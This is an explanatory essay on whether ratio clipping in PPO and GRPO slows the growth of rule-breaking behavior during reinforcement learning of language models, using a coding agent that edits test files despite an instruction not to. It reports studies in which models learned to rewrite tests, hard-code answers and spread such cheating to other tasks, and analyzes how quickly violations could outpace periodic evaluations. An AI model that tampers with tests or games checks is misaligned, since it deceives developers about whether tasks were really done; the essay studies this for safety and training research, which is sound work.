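# Does ratio clipping limit how fast constraint-breaking behavior grows in reinforcement learning?

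## How a rewarded violation grows, and where clipping enters

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several responses to a task, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use this method heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check an answer. The program usually checks only the answer, so a response that breaks one of the developer's rules but answers correctly still gets the full score, and training makes responses like it more common.

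Ratio clipping is a stabilizing rule in two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every possible next token a probability. Clipping stops the algorithm from rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, commonly 20%. A variant called Clip-Higher raises this limit so that the probabilities of rare but useful tokens can rise faster.

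A newly found way of breaking a rule also starts out rare, so the ceiling might limit how fast rule-breaking grows. A violation here means a response that breaks an explicit instruction the reward does not check. An exploit, or reward hack, is a response that earns the reward without doing the intended task, and is a violation when an instruction forbids it. There are four views on how the ceiling affects violations: it slows the growth of new ones, raising it speeds their growth, it sets no firm limit, or it matters mainly by affecting how varied the model's output is.

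### A coding agent and its test files

Suppose, for example, that a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and tells it not to edit the test files. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. When the agent chooses which file to open, the token that begins an edit to the tests has probability 0.001. Attempts that edit the tests pass 90% of the time, compared with 30% for other attempts.

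The numbers are invented, but researchers have built similar set-ups. The 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, used programming problems in which one expected value in the visible tests was wrong. Every set of instructions ended with a rule against modifying, deleting or bypassing tests, but a submission was accepted if and only if it passed the visible tests. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which four tests agree with the specification and one contradicts it. The agent is told that its solution must pass all five to be accepted and that it must not change the test file. These tasks are harsher than the running example because an honest solution never passes.

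Cases from ordinary software work can be less clear. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists, under tampering with tests, an agent that was fixing a bug in the web framework Django. The agent recalled an instruction not to modify the tests, then created a new file in the test directory and ran it. Whether this breaks the instruction is debatable. The running example is a clear violation because the edit changes the file that determines the reward.

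### Why the instruction supplies no gradient

Training moves the weights along a gradient, the direction in which a small change most increases the objective. Each sampled token contributes the direction that makes it more likely, multiplied by the advantage, which is how much better the response scored than the average for its prompt. An instruction not to edit the tests is part of the prompt, so it influences which tokens the model tends to produce, but the advantage doesn't depend on whether the response followed it. A response that passes by editing the tests and one that passes by fixing the bug both score 1, so the algorithm reinforces them equally.

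Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, put this in terms of variance. Suppose the reward is an outcome O plus β times a score Φ for conduct along the way. Within a group of responses to one prompt,

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

When the reward doesn't depend on conduct, β is zero and only the outcome term remains. In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, models trained on outcomes alone learned to solve the tasks but broke the accompanying rules in nearly every episode. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of real shell commands, a penalty on destructive commands cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, with no clear difference in task success. The 4-billion-parameter model rarely solved those tasks with or without the penalty, so the comparison is better evidence about conduct than about whether the penalty reduces competence.

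Li and Shi chose rules that in principle do not determine whether the task succeeds. Test editing is a worse case because it raises the pass rate from 30% to 90%, so the reward reinforces the violation and the instruction does nothing to counter it.

An instruction that the reward does not check can still matter by lowering the probability of a violation at the start of training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles in which both the solution file and the test file were writable. Their most susceptible model reached exploit rates of 80 to 90% during training, but the rate fell below 20% when the prompt explicitly banned modifying the tests. This is plausibly because a rare exploit seldom appears in the model's samples, and training cannot reinforce behavior that is never sampled. The ban also reduced honest solutions, whose rate fell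 to zero under the stricter wording and settled near 40% under the milder one.

### One round of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO. The policy is the model being trained, which gives a probability distribution over next tokens. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Freeze a copy of the policy, π_old, and sample a group of G responses from it for each prompt. All the groups together make up the rollout batch.
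2. Score the responses and turn the scores into advantages.
3. Take one or more gradient steps, each of which changes the policy's weights.
4. Freeze the changed policy as the new π_old and sample again.

The number of gradient steps per batch varies. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per prompt and took one step per batch. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one to four steps as common. *DAPO* (2025), the training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that introduced Clip-Higher, sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and took 16 steps before sampling again.

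The advantage of response i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).

Every token in the response gets this same number. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write it out exactly. With k successes among G responses the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, a success gets (G − k)/(Gσ), and a failure gets −k/(Gσ). For a group of 16 this yields:

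| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.48 | −0.67 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 0 or 16 | no gradient | no gradient | 0 |

The pass rate in the running example is near 30%, so a typical group has five successes. If one of the five edited the tests, each of its tokens, including the one that began the edit, gets an advantage of 1.48, the same as the tokens in the four honest successes.

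Training rewards the violation the same as an honest success, but the violation gains ground because it succeeds more often. Over many groups, the token that begins an edit has an average advantage of about (0.9 − 0.3)/0.46, or 1.3. Honest choices at the same point average almost exactly zero because they make up nearly the whole group, so their average reward is close to the group mean that the algorithm uses as its baseline. If honest attempts also passed 90% of the time, the edit would have no average advantage.

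The most important case is a group with only one success. If the model cannot solve a prompt honestly, every response scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt until one response edits the tests and passes. That response gets an advantage of 3.87, about 2.6 times what it would get as one of five successes. All the problems with a deliberately wrong test are of this kind. However, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the whole group's update is σ times the difference between the average success and the average failure. This multiplier is smaller for a group with one success than for a group with five (0.24 against 0.46), but all of the upward push falls on a single response.

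Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by σ, lacks this feature. It gives a lone success an advantage of 0.94 and each of five successes an advantage of 0.69.

### The clipped objective

During the gradient steps the policy drifts away from the frozen copy that wrote the responses. The algorithm tracks the drift with an importance ratio for each sampled token:

r = π(token | prompt and text so far) / π_old(token | prompt and text so far).

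If the edit token had probability 0.001 when the copy sampled it and has 0.0011 now, r is 1.1. Before the first gradient step every ratio is exactly 1. The quantity that the algorithm then maximizes, averaged over tokens, is

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)A).

The clip function returns r when r lies between the two bounds and the nearer bound otherwise. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses separate ε values for the two bounds, while the original form used a single ε for both. *DAPO* set ε_low to 0.2 and ε_high to 0.28.

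Where the expression stops changing with r, the token contributes no gradient. There are six cases, which Lambert works through one by one.

| Advantage | Ratio r | Value of the objective | Effect of the token's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 1 − ε_low | rA | Raises the probability |
| Positive | Between the bounds | rA | Raises the probability |
| Positive | Above 1 + ε_high | (1 + ε_high)A, constant | None |
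| Negative | Below 1 − ε_low | (1 − ε_low)A, constant | None |
| Negative | Between the bounds | rA | Lowers the probability |
| Negative | Above 1 + ε_high | rA | Lowers the probability |

When both bounds are 0.2 and an edit token's advantage is 1.48, the objective at r = 1.1 is 1.63. Raising r further would increase it, so the gradient pushes the token's probability up. At r = 1.3, the unclipped product is 1.92 and the clipped product is 1.78. The objective is the smaller value, 1.78, which stays constant as r rises, so the gradient is zero. The ceiling for this token is therefore a probability of 0.0012.

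Now suppose the edit failed and its advantage is −0.67. At r = 1.3, the unclipped product is −0.87 and the clipped product is −0.80. The objective uses the smaller value, −0.87, so the gradient is nonzero and pushes the token's probability back down. The gradient becomes zero only once r falls below 0.8, so the lower clip limits how much one batch suppresses a penalized token.

The rule deliberately ignores a change in the ratio when the change would improve the objective, but counts it when the change would worsen it. Clipping only removes gradient, so it doesn't push a successful token's ratio back down once it is above the ceiling.

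Clipping also applies to each token separately, while the advantage is computed for the whole response. In a response that edits the tests, the token that begins the edit is rare, but the tokens that follow may be quite ordinary once the agent has opened the test file. Clipping can therefore remove the gradient from the token that begins the edit while the rest of the response is still fully reinforced.

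### From a limit on divergence to a limit on ratios

Ratio clipping grew out of work on how far to change a policy in each update, not on containing misbehavior. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) addressed this step-size problem for simulated robots and Atari games. An algorithm that learns from samples can estimate how well a changed policy would do by reweighting the old policy's data. If the change is small enough, an improvement in this estimate guarantees a real improvement, but that fact alone doesn't establish how small the change must be. Kakade and Langford had given an explicit lower bound on the improvement in 2002, but it covered only new policies formed by mixing the old policy with another one.

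Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to general policies and based their method, TRPO, on the result. The new policy's true performance is at least the estimate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, under the old distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of old probability to new.) Maximizing this bound can never make the policy worse, but the theoretical constant is so large that the steps would be tiny. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a constraint. Each update maximizes the estimate while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over the situations in the data, below a limit δ. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

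To get the same reliability with a simpler method, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with the clip. They compared the options on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any clip or penalty, the average score was −0.39. Clipping scored 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3, and the best KL penalty scored 0.74. *DAPO* describes 0.2 as the default in most algorithms. The networks in that comparison had two hidden layers of 64 units and produced continuous movements, so the tests did not include anything like a token with a probability of one in a thousand.

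The replacement made a large difference for rare tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, produces a KL divergence of about 0.02 at that position. If the other tokens shrink in proportion, the same divergence allows a token at 0.001 to rise to about 0.024. That is a factor of 24, whereas the clip stops rewarding growth at a factor of 1.2.

Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, gives a similar result. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which covers language-model training, starts from TRPO's bound in this form. The rise from 0.001 to 0.024 is a change of 0.023 in total variation, and the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is a change of 0.1. So the idea that clipping holds back rare violations depends on a property of the ratio that the trust region, which clipping stands in for, does not have.

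### The ceiling resets with every batch

The denominator of the ratio is the token's probability under the policy that sampled the current batch. In PPO's published algorithm, the last line of each iteration sets the old weights equal to the new ones. The algorithms in *DeepSeekMath* and *DAPO* do the same just before sampling. If the edit token finishes one batch with a probability of 0.0012, the next batch starts with a ratio of 1 and a ceiling 20% above 0.0012. The clip therefore limits growth per rollout batch, and that limit doesn't depend on the token's probability when training began.

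Some versions of GRPO add a KL penalty to the objective. Unlike clipping, it penalizes the policy for its total distance from a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so it accounts for accumulated change as long as that reference stays fixed. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models also omit it. In those runs, neither clipping nor a KL penalty keeps the probability of the edit token near its original 0.001.

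The effect of clipping also depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. If each batch is used for only one step, as in strictly on-policy training, every ratio equals 1 when the algorithm computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. The run in *DeepSeekMath* used one step per batch.

### Discovery, amplification and spread

"Growth" covers three processes, and clipping bears on each of them differently.

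Discovery is the first time a rewarded violation is sampled. In the running example, a group of 16 responses contains at least one edit about 1.6% of the time. A batch the size of *DAPO*'s, with 8,192 responses, would contain about eight edits on average if every prompt offered the same opening. If the probability of an edit were 0.0001 per response, the batch would contain fewer than one on average. Clipping does not directly affect discovery, because the ratio is computed only for tokens that have been sampled.

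For a forbidden or unintended act to become more common, it must also work when the model samples it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to the function that tested their code, with no instruction for or against using it. Both models rewrote the tests in many responses from the first step, but mostly failed because their own solutions could not pass the new assertions. The models then went back to ordinary solving for roughly 15 steps. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always succeed, and the exploit dominated from then on.

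A model's earlier training also affects whether it discovers an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and two found the exploit. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions, of which 1.2% happened to contain exploits. Several of those models started with exploit rates near zero but were exploiting the tests within 100 steps.

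Amplification is the rise in a violation's probability on the prompts where the model sampled it. The ceiling acts directly at this stage because the batch contains the edit token, its advantage is positive and its ratio is climbing. The size of that advantage depends on how often honest attempts earn reward. Wu and Tang varied this by capping the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. In both models, the exploit took over sooner when the cap was lower. On easier problems, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, kept solving honestly and never went back to rewriting tests. This fits the advantage formula, which gives each success more weight when successes are rare.

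Spread is the rise of the violation on other prompts. All prompts share the same weights, so a gradient step that makes test editing more likely on one task can also make it more likely on tasks that were not in the batch. Khalifa and colleagues checked their trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests had copied expected values or returned hard-coded answers. For one coding model, that share rose from 4% before their training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For another, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning, so most of the increase came from reinforcement learning. The form of cheating also changed, from tampering with files on the puzzles to writing test answers into solutions on HumanEval.

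The ratios don't measure the violation's spread to other prompts as it happens, because they are computed only for tokens in the current batch. When a later batch includes one of those prompts, the frozen copy that samples the responses already assigns the violation a higher probability, so the ratio starts from 1 there too. Clipping can slow the spread only indirectly, by weakening the updates on prompts where the violation has already appeared.

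## The case that clipping slows a rare violation

The argument that clipping slows the growth of a violation is mostly arithmetic. If a rewarded token's probability ratio is no higher than the upper clip bound at the end of a rollout batch, its new probability is at most 1 + ε_high times its old one. With ε_high at 0.2, a token with probability 0.5 can then gain at most 0.1 in one batch, while a token with probability 0.001 can gain at most 0.0002.

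*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping puts no hard bound on the parameter update, so the ceiling may not hold. The batch counts below are the fewest possible only if it does, and they apply only to training that takes several gradient steps per batch.

### Room for growth in proportion to probability

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UP*, derive the limit by asking how far a rewarded token's probability can still rise before its gradient disappears. They call this amount the probability capacity. For a token whose probability was π_old at sampling and is π now, it equals

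min(1, (1 + ε_high)π_old) − π,

or zero once π has passed the ceiling. A token that starts at 0.01 can gain at most 0.0028 when ε_high is 0.28.

In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach the same limit from the other direction. They start with the range of ratios inside the clip, multiply it by π_old and subtract π_old, which gives

−ε_low π_old ≤ π − π_old ≤ ε_high π_old.

With ε_high at 0.2, a token with probability 0.08 can gain at most 0.016, although it has room to rise by 0.92. Li and colleagues calculate that allowing it to gain 0.4 would require an ε_high of about 5. At that setting, the limit for a token with probability 0.8 would be a gain of 4.0, which would not restrict it because its probability can rise by only 0.2.

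Both groups regard the limit as a defect because they train models on mathematics, where a rare token may begin a correct solution that the model has barely tried. Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, using the same figures as the running example. Clipping stops a token that starts at probability 0.001 once it reaches 0.0012, an increase of 0.0002. Their rule lets any token move by 0.1, which is 500 times as much. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes how clipping holds back promising moves before they become established.

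These works are about finding good solutions, so applying the limit to violations requires a short inference from the formula. The formula depends only on the token's old probability, its current probability and the sign of its advantage, not on what the token does. If the ceiling limits a token that begins an unusual proof, it limits a token that begins an edit to the test files just as much.

A larger advantage doesn't raise the ceiling either. In *The Clipping Function in PPO*, Liu (2026) proves that if a choice's advantage is sometimes positive and sometimes negative but positive on average, the clipped objective is highest at a ratio of exactly 1 + ε, however large the average is. Test edits fit this description because most of them pass and a few fail. The failures still push the probability of a test edit down when the ratio is above 1 + ε.

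This matters most on prompts that the model cannot solve honestly, where the first edit that passes gets an advantage of 3.87. The larger advantage can bring the token's probability to its ceiling in fewer gradient steps, but the ceiling is still 0.0012. Liu's result assumes many samples of the same choice, however. If a batch contains only one edit and it passes, no failing edit lowers the ratio.

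### How many batches a takeover needs

If the token reaches its ceiling in every batch, its probability after n batches is p₀(1 + ε_high)ⁿ, where p₀ is the starting value. This is exponential growth, like compound interest at 20% per batch. The number of batches needed to reach a probability p is at least

n = ln(p/p₀) / ln(1 + ε_high).

If each batch can multiply a violation's probability by at most 1.2, raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least 35 batches, since ln 500 / ln 1.2 ≈ 34.1. Other starting probabilities give the following minimums.

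| Starting probability | Fewest batches to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 35 |
| 0.0001 | 47 |
| 0.000001 | 72 |

An instruction that makes the violation rarer at the start delays the takeover by between 12 and 13 batches for each tenfold drop in the starting probability. It also makes discovery less likely.

The real time could be longer, because these minimums assume that every batch contains the token. Xie and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, so each batch would contain about four edits at a rate of 0.001. With 8 responses to each of 64 prompts, only about 40% of batches would contain an edit, and in the others the objective would have no term for that token.

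If the edit token's probability grew as fast as the clip allows, it would be 0.006 after 10 batches, 0.04 after 20 and 0.24 after 30, and it could reach 1 after 38. Most of the increase would come in the last eight batches. The clip therefore limits how fast the violation grows but not how common it can become. Once the probability passes about 0.83, the ceiling for the next batch is above 1, so the clip no longer limits increases. Keeping the violation rare requires some other part of the training, such as a KL penalty or a reward that checks the instruction.

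Thirty-five batches is a small part of an ordinary run. Xie and colleagues trained on mathematics for 208 batches, so a violation found at the start could take over after a sixth of the run. Li and colleagues trained for 500 or 800 steps with the same software. Even a one-in-a-million violation needs only 72 batches to take over once training begins to reinforce it.

### Violations that need several unlikely tokens

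So far the violation has depended on one token, but a coding agent may need to make several unlikely choices in a row: look in the test directory, open a file for writing, and change an expected value. The probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, and each token has its own ceiling.

Suppose there are three such tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, so the sequence again starts at 0.001. If each token's probability can grow by a factor of 1.2 per batch, the sequence's probability can grow by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.73, and the minimum falls from 35 batches to 12. With ten tokens, each at about 0.5, the minimum is four batches.

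The minimum also depends on how evenly the improbability is spread across the tokens. If the three probabilities are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, the product is still 0.001, but the minimum is 22 batches. The two likelier tokens soon approach a probability of 1 and cannot grow further, so the rarest one determines the minimum. Clipping therefore slows a violation a lot if it depends on one very unlikely decision, but only a little if the model reaches it through many slightly unlikely steps.

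A limit on single tokens can miss a large change in the probability of a whole response. Xie and colleagues took 31 gradient steps on one batch of responses to mathematics problems, each up to 4,096 tokens long. Averaged over the tokens of a response, the ratio stayed within about 1% of 1. Yet at a checkpoint from a GRPO run, the logarithm of the whole response's ratio had a mean absolute value of 11.7, which corresponds to a factor of more than 100,000 up or down.

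That doesn't mean a violation could become 100,000 times more common in one batch. Most of those tokens are ordinary wording. A model can word the same edit in many ways, and some become more likely while others become less likely. The share of responses that edit the tests depends on the few tokens where the agent could have done something else. The estimate of 12 or 22 batches is a better guide than the drift of the whole text, but it requires knowing where those tokens are.

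### Why a KL trust region would allow more

A KL limit like TRPO's leaves a rare token far more room than the clip does, and the exact amount is easy to work out. If one token's probability goes from p to q and all other tokens shrink in proportion, the divergence at that position is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Li and colleagues prove that changing one token's probability produces the smallest divergence when the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion. Raising the edit token from 0.001 to 0.01 this way produces a divergence of 0.0067 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A TRPO limit of 0.01 would allow this tenfold rise in a single update. The clip stops the token at 0.0012, where the divergence is less than 0.2% of that limit.

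The next table gives the highest probability a token can reach in one update under each rule.

| Starting probability | Ratio clip at 1.2 | KL limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0135 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.148 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.570 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.852 |

Clipping is stricter than the KL limit for tokens that start below a probability of about 0.35, and looser for tokens that start above it. Under the KL limit, the edit token could go from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 11 updates, instead of 35 under clipping. It could rise even faster under TRPO, which limits the average change across positions and so allows large changes at a few positions if the changes elsewhere are small.

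The difference arises because KL divergence weights a change by how often the model makes the choice. For small changes it is roughly p(r − 1)²/(2(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the choice and r is the ratio. At a fixed ratio, changing a token that is ten times rarer adds about a tenth as much KL divergence, but the clip depends only on r. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the clip as a single-sample test of a quantity that should be an average. That quantity, total variation, is half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's choices, while the clip checks |r − 1| only for the sampled token.

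The same fault makes the clip too loose for common tokens. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, just inside a lower clip of 0.8, so the gradient still applies. But about a fifth of the model's choices at that point have changed, and the divergence is 0.18 nats, 18 times the limit of 0.01.

This strictness about rare actions is poorly placed for stable training, but it happens to help someone worried about one rare, forbidden act. A rise in the probability of test editing from 0.001 to 0.0135 makes it more than 13 times as common, yet hardly changes the model's overall behavior, which is all that a trust region measures.

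Qi and colleagues also tested whether ratio clipping slows learning from rare tokens, and their results only partly support this view. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and removed the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 when sampled. The training reward rose much faster. Removing only the upper clip for those tokens did not speed up learning significantly, while removing only the lower clip sped up early learning, but the reward later dropped.

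This result suggests that the upper clip, which would limit a rewarded violation, does not slow learning much in general. It is weaker evidence about any particular token, because the training reward averages over thousands of responses. The upper clip could delay one rare behavior by many batches without visibly changing that average. The baseline in this experiment also already had a slightly looser upper clip, at 1.28 rather than 1.2.

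### When the clip changes the race with honest solutions

One objection is that clipping slows rare honest solutions too. If it slows everything rare by the same amount, it might only delay the violation's growth. Whether it does more depends on how common the honest solution is and how often it passes.

Suppose an honest approach, which obeys the instruction, is also rare and passes half the time. Against a group average of 30%, its average advantage is about 0.43, a third of the violation's 1.3. If growth without a clip is exponential at a rate proportional to the advantage, and the violation doubles in every batch, the honest approach grows by 26% per batch. After ten batches, the violation would be about 1,000 times as common as at the start, and the honest approach about 10 times. With a ceiling of 1.2, both would be about 6 times as common if they reached the ceiling in every batch,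 so the clip would remove the benefit that the violation gets from passing more often.

Slowing the violation can also help when honest success is already fairly common, because the violation's lead in pass rate shrinks as the model gets better at the task. If the honest pass rate rose by two percentage points per batch, it would go from 30% to the violation's 90% in 30 batches. By then, the violation would have a probability of at most 0.24 and no average advantage. It would stop growing, but it would shrink only if honest attempts began to pass more often than it did. If the honest pass rate rose by only half a point per batch, it would still be below 50% at batch 35, when the violation could already appear in most attempts. Wu and Tang's result with Phi-4-mini on easier problems is consistent with the faster improvement.

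But the clip works against compliance when the violation starts out more common than the honest solution. If the violation starts at 0.05 and the honest solution at 0.001, the violation can reach a majority in 13 batches, by which time the honest solution can have reached at most 0.011. This holds even if the honest solution passes every time and so has the larger advantage, because the ceiling on growth keeps it from catching up. The clip also favors a violation made of several mildly unlikely steps over an honest solution that needs one very unlikely idea, since the sequence of steps can grow by a factor of 1.73 per batch and the idea by only 1.2.

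On problems with a deliberately wrong test there is no race, because no honest solution passes. Clipping can only delay the violation there.

### What a delay is worth

A delay is useful if it gives someone time to notice the violation and act. In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues evaluated their models every 5 or 10 training steps. Over 35 batches, that allows seven evaluations at the shorter interval or three at the longer one, though the early ones are unlikely to find anything. After 10 batches of growth at the ceiling, at most 0.6% of responses would edit the tests, and a developer who read 100 responses would have slightly less than an even chance of seeing one that did.

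A better measure is the time between when the violation becomes easy to notice and when it dominates. If those points are 5% and 50% of responses, the ceiling stretches the interval to about 13 batches. Evaluations at steps 25 and 30 would fall within it, when the violation's share could be 10% and 24%. A violation that doubled with every batch would go from 5% to 50% in four batches, which could happen between two evaluations. The length of the interval depends only on the growth rate, so a violation that starts out rarer takes longer to become noticeable, but no longer to dominate after that.

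The evaluation also has to be able to detect the violation. Qi and colleagues tracked scores on competition mathematics, which would not reveal edited tests, and the training reward would rise as usual. They met a related problem when they trained a chat model against a learned reward model, using their own replacement for ratio clipping. The reward climbed from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, while scores on AlpacaEval, a separate test of response quality, fell at the later checkpoints. They took this as a sign of reward hacking and reported the checkpoint from step 150. The chat model was not breaking an instruction, but the case shows that to benefit from a delay, a developer needs a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common and a test that is independent of the reward.

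With ordinary GRPO, the reward in the same set-up rose more slowly, from 37 at step 150 to 45 at step 450. This is consistent with clipping slowing all pursuit of the reward, good or bad, but it isn't evidence that clipping slows the exploit in particular, because the two methods limit both common and rare tokens differently.

Clipping can slow a violation enough that training ends before it becomes common. If the ceiling holds, a violation with probability 0.001 that is first reinforced with fewer than 35 batches left cannot reach half of all responses by the end. But the finished model keeps any increase that occurred. After 20 batches the probability could be 0.038, which a small evaluation could miss, and if a developer continued training from that checkpoint, the violation could reach a majority of responses in 15 batches instead of 35. *What Broke & Why* warns of a similar mistake in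 a different setting, where a change to the clip delayed a loss of variety in the model's output long enough to look like a fix.

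## The case that a higher upper clip speeds violations up

If the upper clip delays a rare violation by limiting how fast each token's probability can grow, raising the clip should shorten the delay. Several research groups have raised it since 2025, and some have removed it, because it also delays rare good ideas.

### Why DAPO raised the ceiling

*DAPO* introduced Clip-Higher in March 2025 to counter a loss of variety in the model's outputs. In early runs with ordinary PPO and GRPO, entropy (how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are) fell quickly, and the model gave nearly identical responses to some prompts, which is a problem because a group of identical responses provides no gradient.

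The researchers traced part of the problem to the upper clip. Park and colleagues later found that this clip does lower entropy. Its ceiling is proportional to a token's probability, so it holds back rare tokens much more than common ones. Clip-Higher therefore raises ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28. It leaves ε_low at 0.2 because raising it would let training push unlikely tokens toward zero probability.

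They tested the recipe on a 32-billion-parameter base model, adding one component at a time and measuring accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American competition math problems. Ordinary GRPO reached 30%. Ignoring responses that ran over the length limit raised this to 36%, and adding Clip-Higher raised it to 38%. Three more components brought the full recipe to 50%. Clip-Higher kept entropy from collapsing, as intended, but it accounts for only two of the 20 percentage points gained, at least when added in that order.

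The ablation has no separate entry for dropping the KL penalty. Unlike the clip, the penalty does not reset with every batch. Suppose the edit token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5 and the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion. The policy is then 2.76 nats from the reference at that position, and a KL penalty would continue to penalize that distance however slowly the probability rose. A developer who moves from GRPO with a KL penalty to the full DAPO recipe both raises the upper clip and removes the penalty.

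Dynamic sampling was the DAPO component that raised accuracy the most, by eight points, and it could also affect violations. It discards prompts whose responses all pass or all fail, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. On a problem with a deliberately wrong test, every honest response fails, so the prompt enters the batch only if some response passes by editing the tests. The extra sampling also gives the model more chances to find such an edit. If violations grew faster under DAPO than under ordinary GRPO, that comparison alone would not show that the higher ceiling was the cause.

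### The same room for a violation

Clip-Higher raises the upper clip limit for every token with a positive advantage, so a successful edit to the tests gets the same higher limit as a real fix. The algorithm would need a signal that separates honest solutions from violations to reserve the higher limit for honest ones, and a developer who had that signal could put it in the reward instead.

With a ceiling of 1.28, the edit token needs at least 26 batches to rise from 0.001 to 0.5, since ln 500 / ln 1.28 ≈ 25.2. With a ceiling of 1.2, it needs at least 35.

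| Starting probability | Fewest batches to reach 0.5 at 1.2 | Fewest batches to reach 0.5 at 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 35 | 26 |
| 0.0001 | 47 | 35 |
| 0.000001 | 72 | 54 |

Raising the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.28 reduces the number of batches needed by about a quarter, apart from rounding, whatever the starting probability. A violation that starts at 0.0001 needs 35 batches with a ceiling of 1.28, the same number as one that starts at 0.001 with a ceiling of 1.2. So if an instruction makes a violation ten times rarer at the start, lowering its probability from 0.001 to 0.0001, the higher ceiling cancels the resulting delay in amplification, though the violation remains harder to discover.

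A violation that takes a quarter fewer batches to spread can also be much more common at a given point in training. If the edit token grew as fast as the clip allows, its probability after 20 batches would be 0.14 at the higher ceiling and 0.04 at the lower one. After 26 batches, the figures would be 0.61 and 0.11. The rise from 5% to 50% of responses would take about 9 batches instead of 13, so a developer who evaluates the model every 10 batches could miss the whole rise.

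These figures assume the token reaches its ceiling in every batch. If the violation would grow by only 10% per batch without a clip, raising the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.28 doesn't change its growth.

### Rules that loosen the ceiling further

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters, describes Clip-Higher as less effective in a set-up with 16 rounds of updates per batch. Rare words that often begin a change of direction, such as "However" and "Wait", tended to pass the ceiling after the first update and contribute nothing to later ones. The MiniMax team replaced the clip with a rule called CISPO. Ordinary clipping multiplies a rewarded token's upward push by the ratio r until r passes the ceiling, and by zero after that. CISPO multiplies the push by r up to a cap, and by the cap after that:

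weight = min(r, 1 + ε) × A.

With an illustrative cap of 1.28, an edit token with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of 1.48 gets a weight of 1.89, while Clip-Higher would give it zero. The cap limits how much the token contributes to each update, but the token keeps contributing, so the rule doesn't limit how high its probability can rise within a batch.

CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 accuracy in half the training steps on a 32-billion-parameter base model of the same kind as DAPO's. But while the MiniMax team was extending the maximum response length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the later parts of responses degenerated into garbled text, and the team lowered CISPO's cap as one of its remedies.

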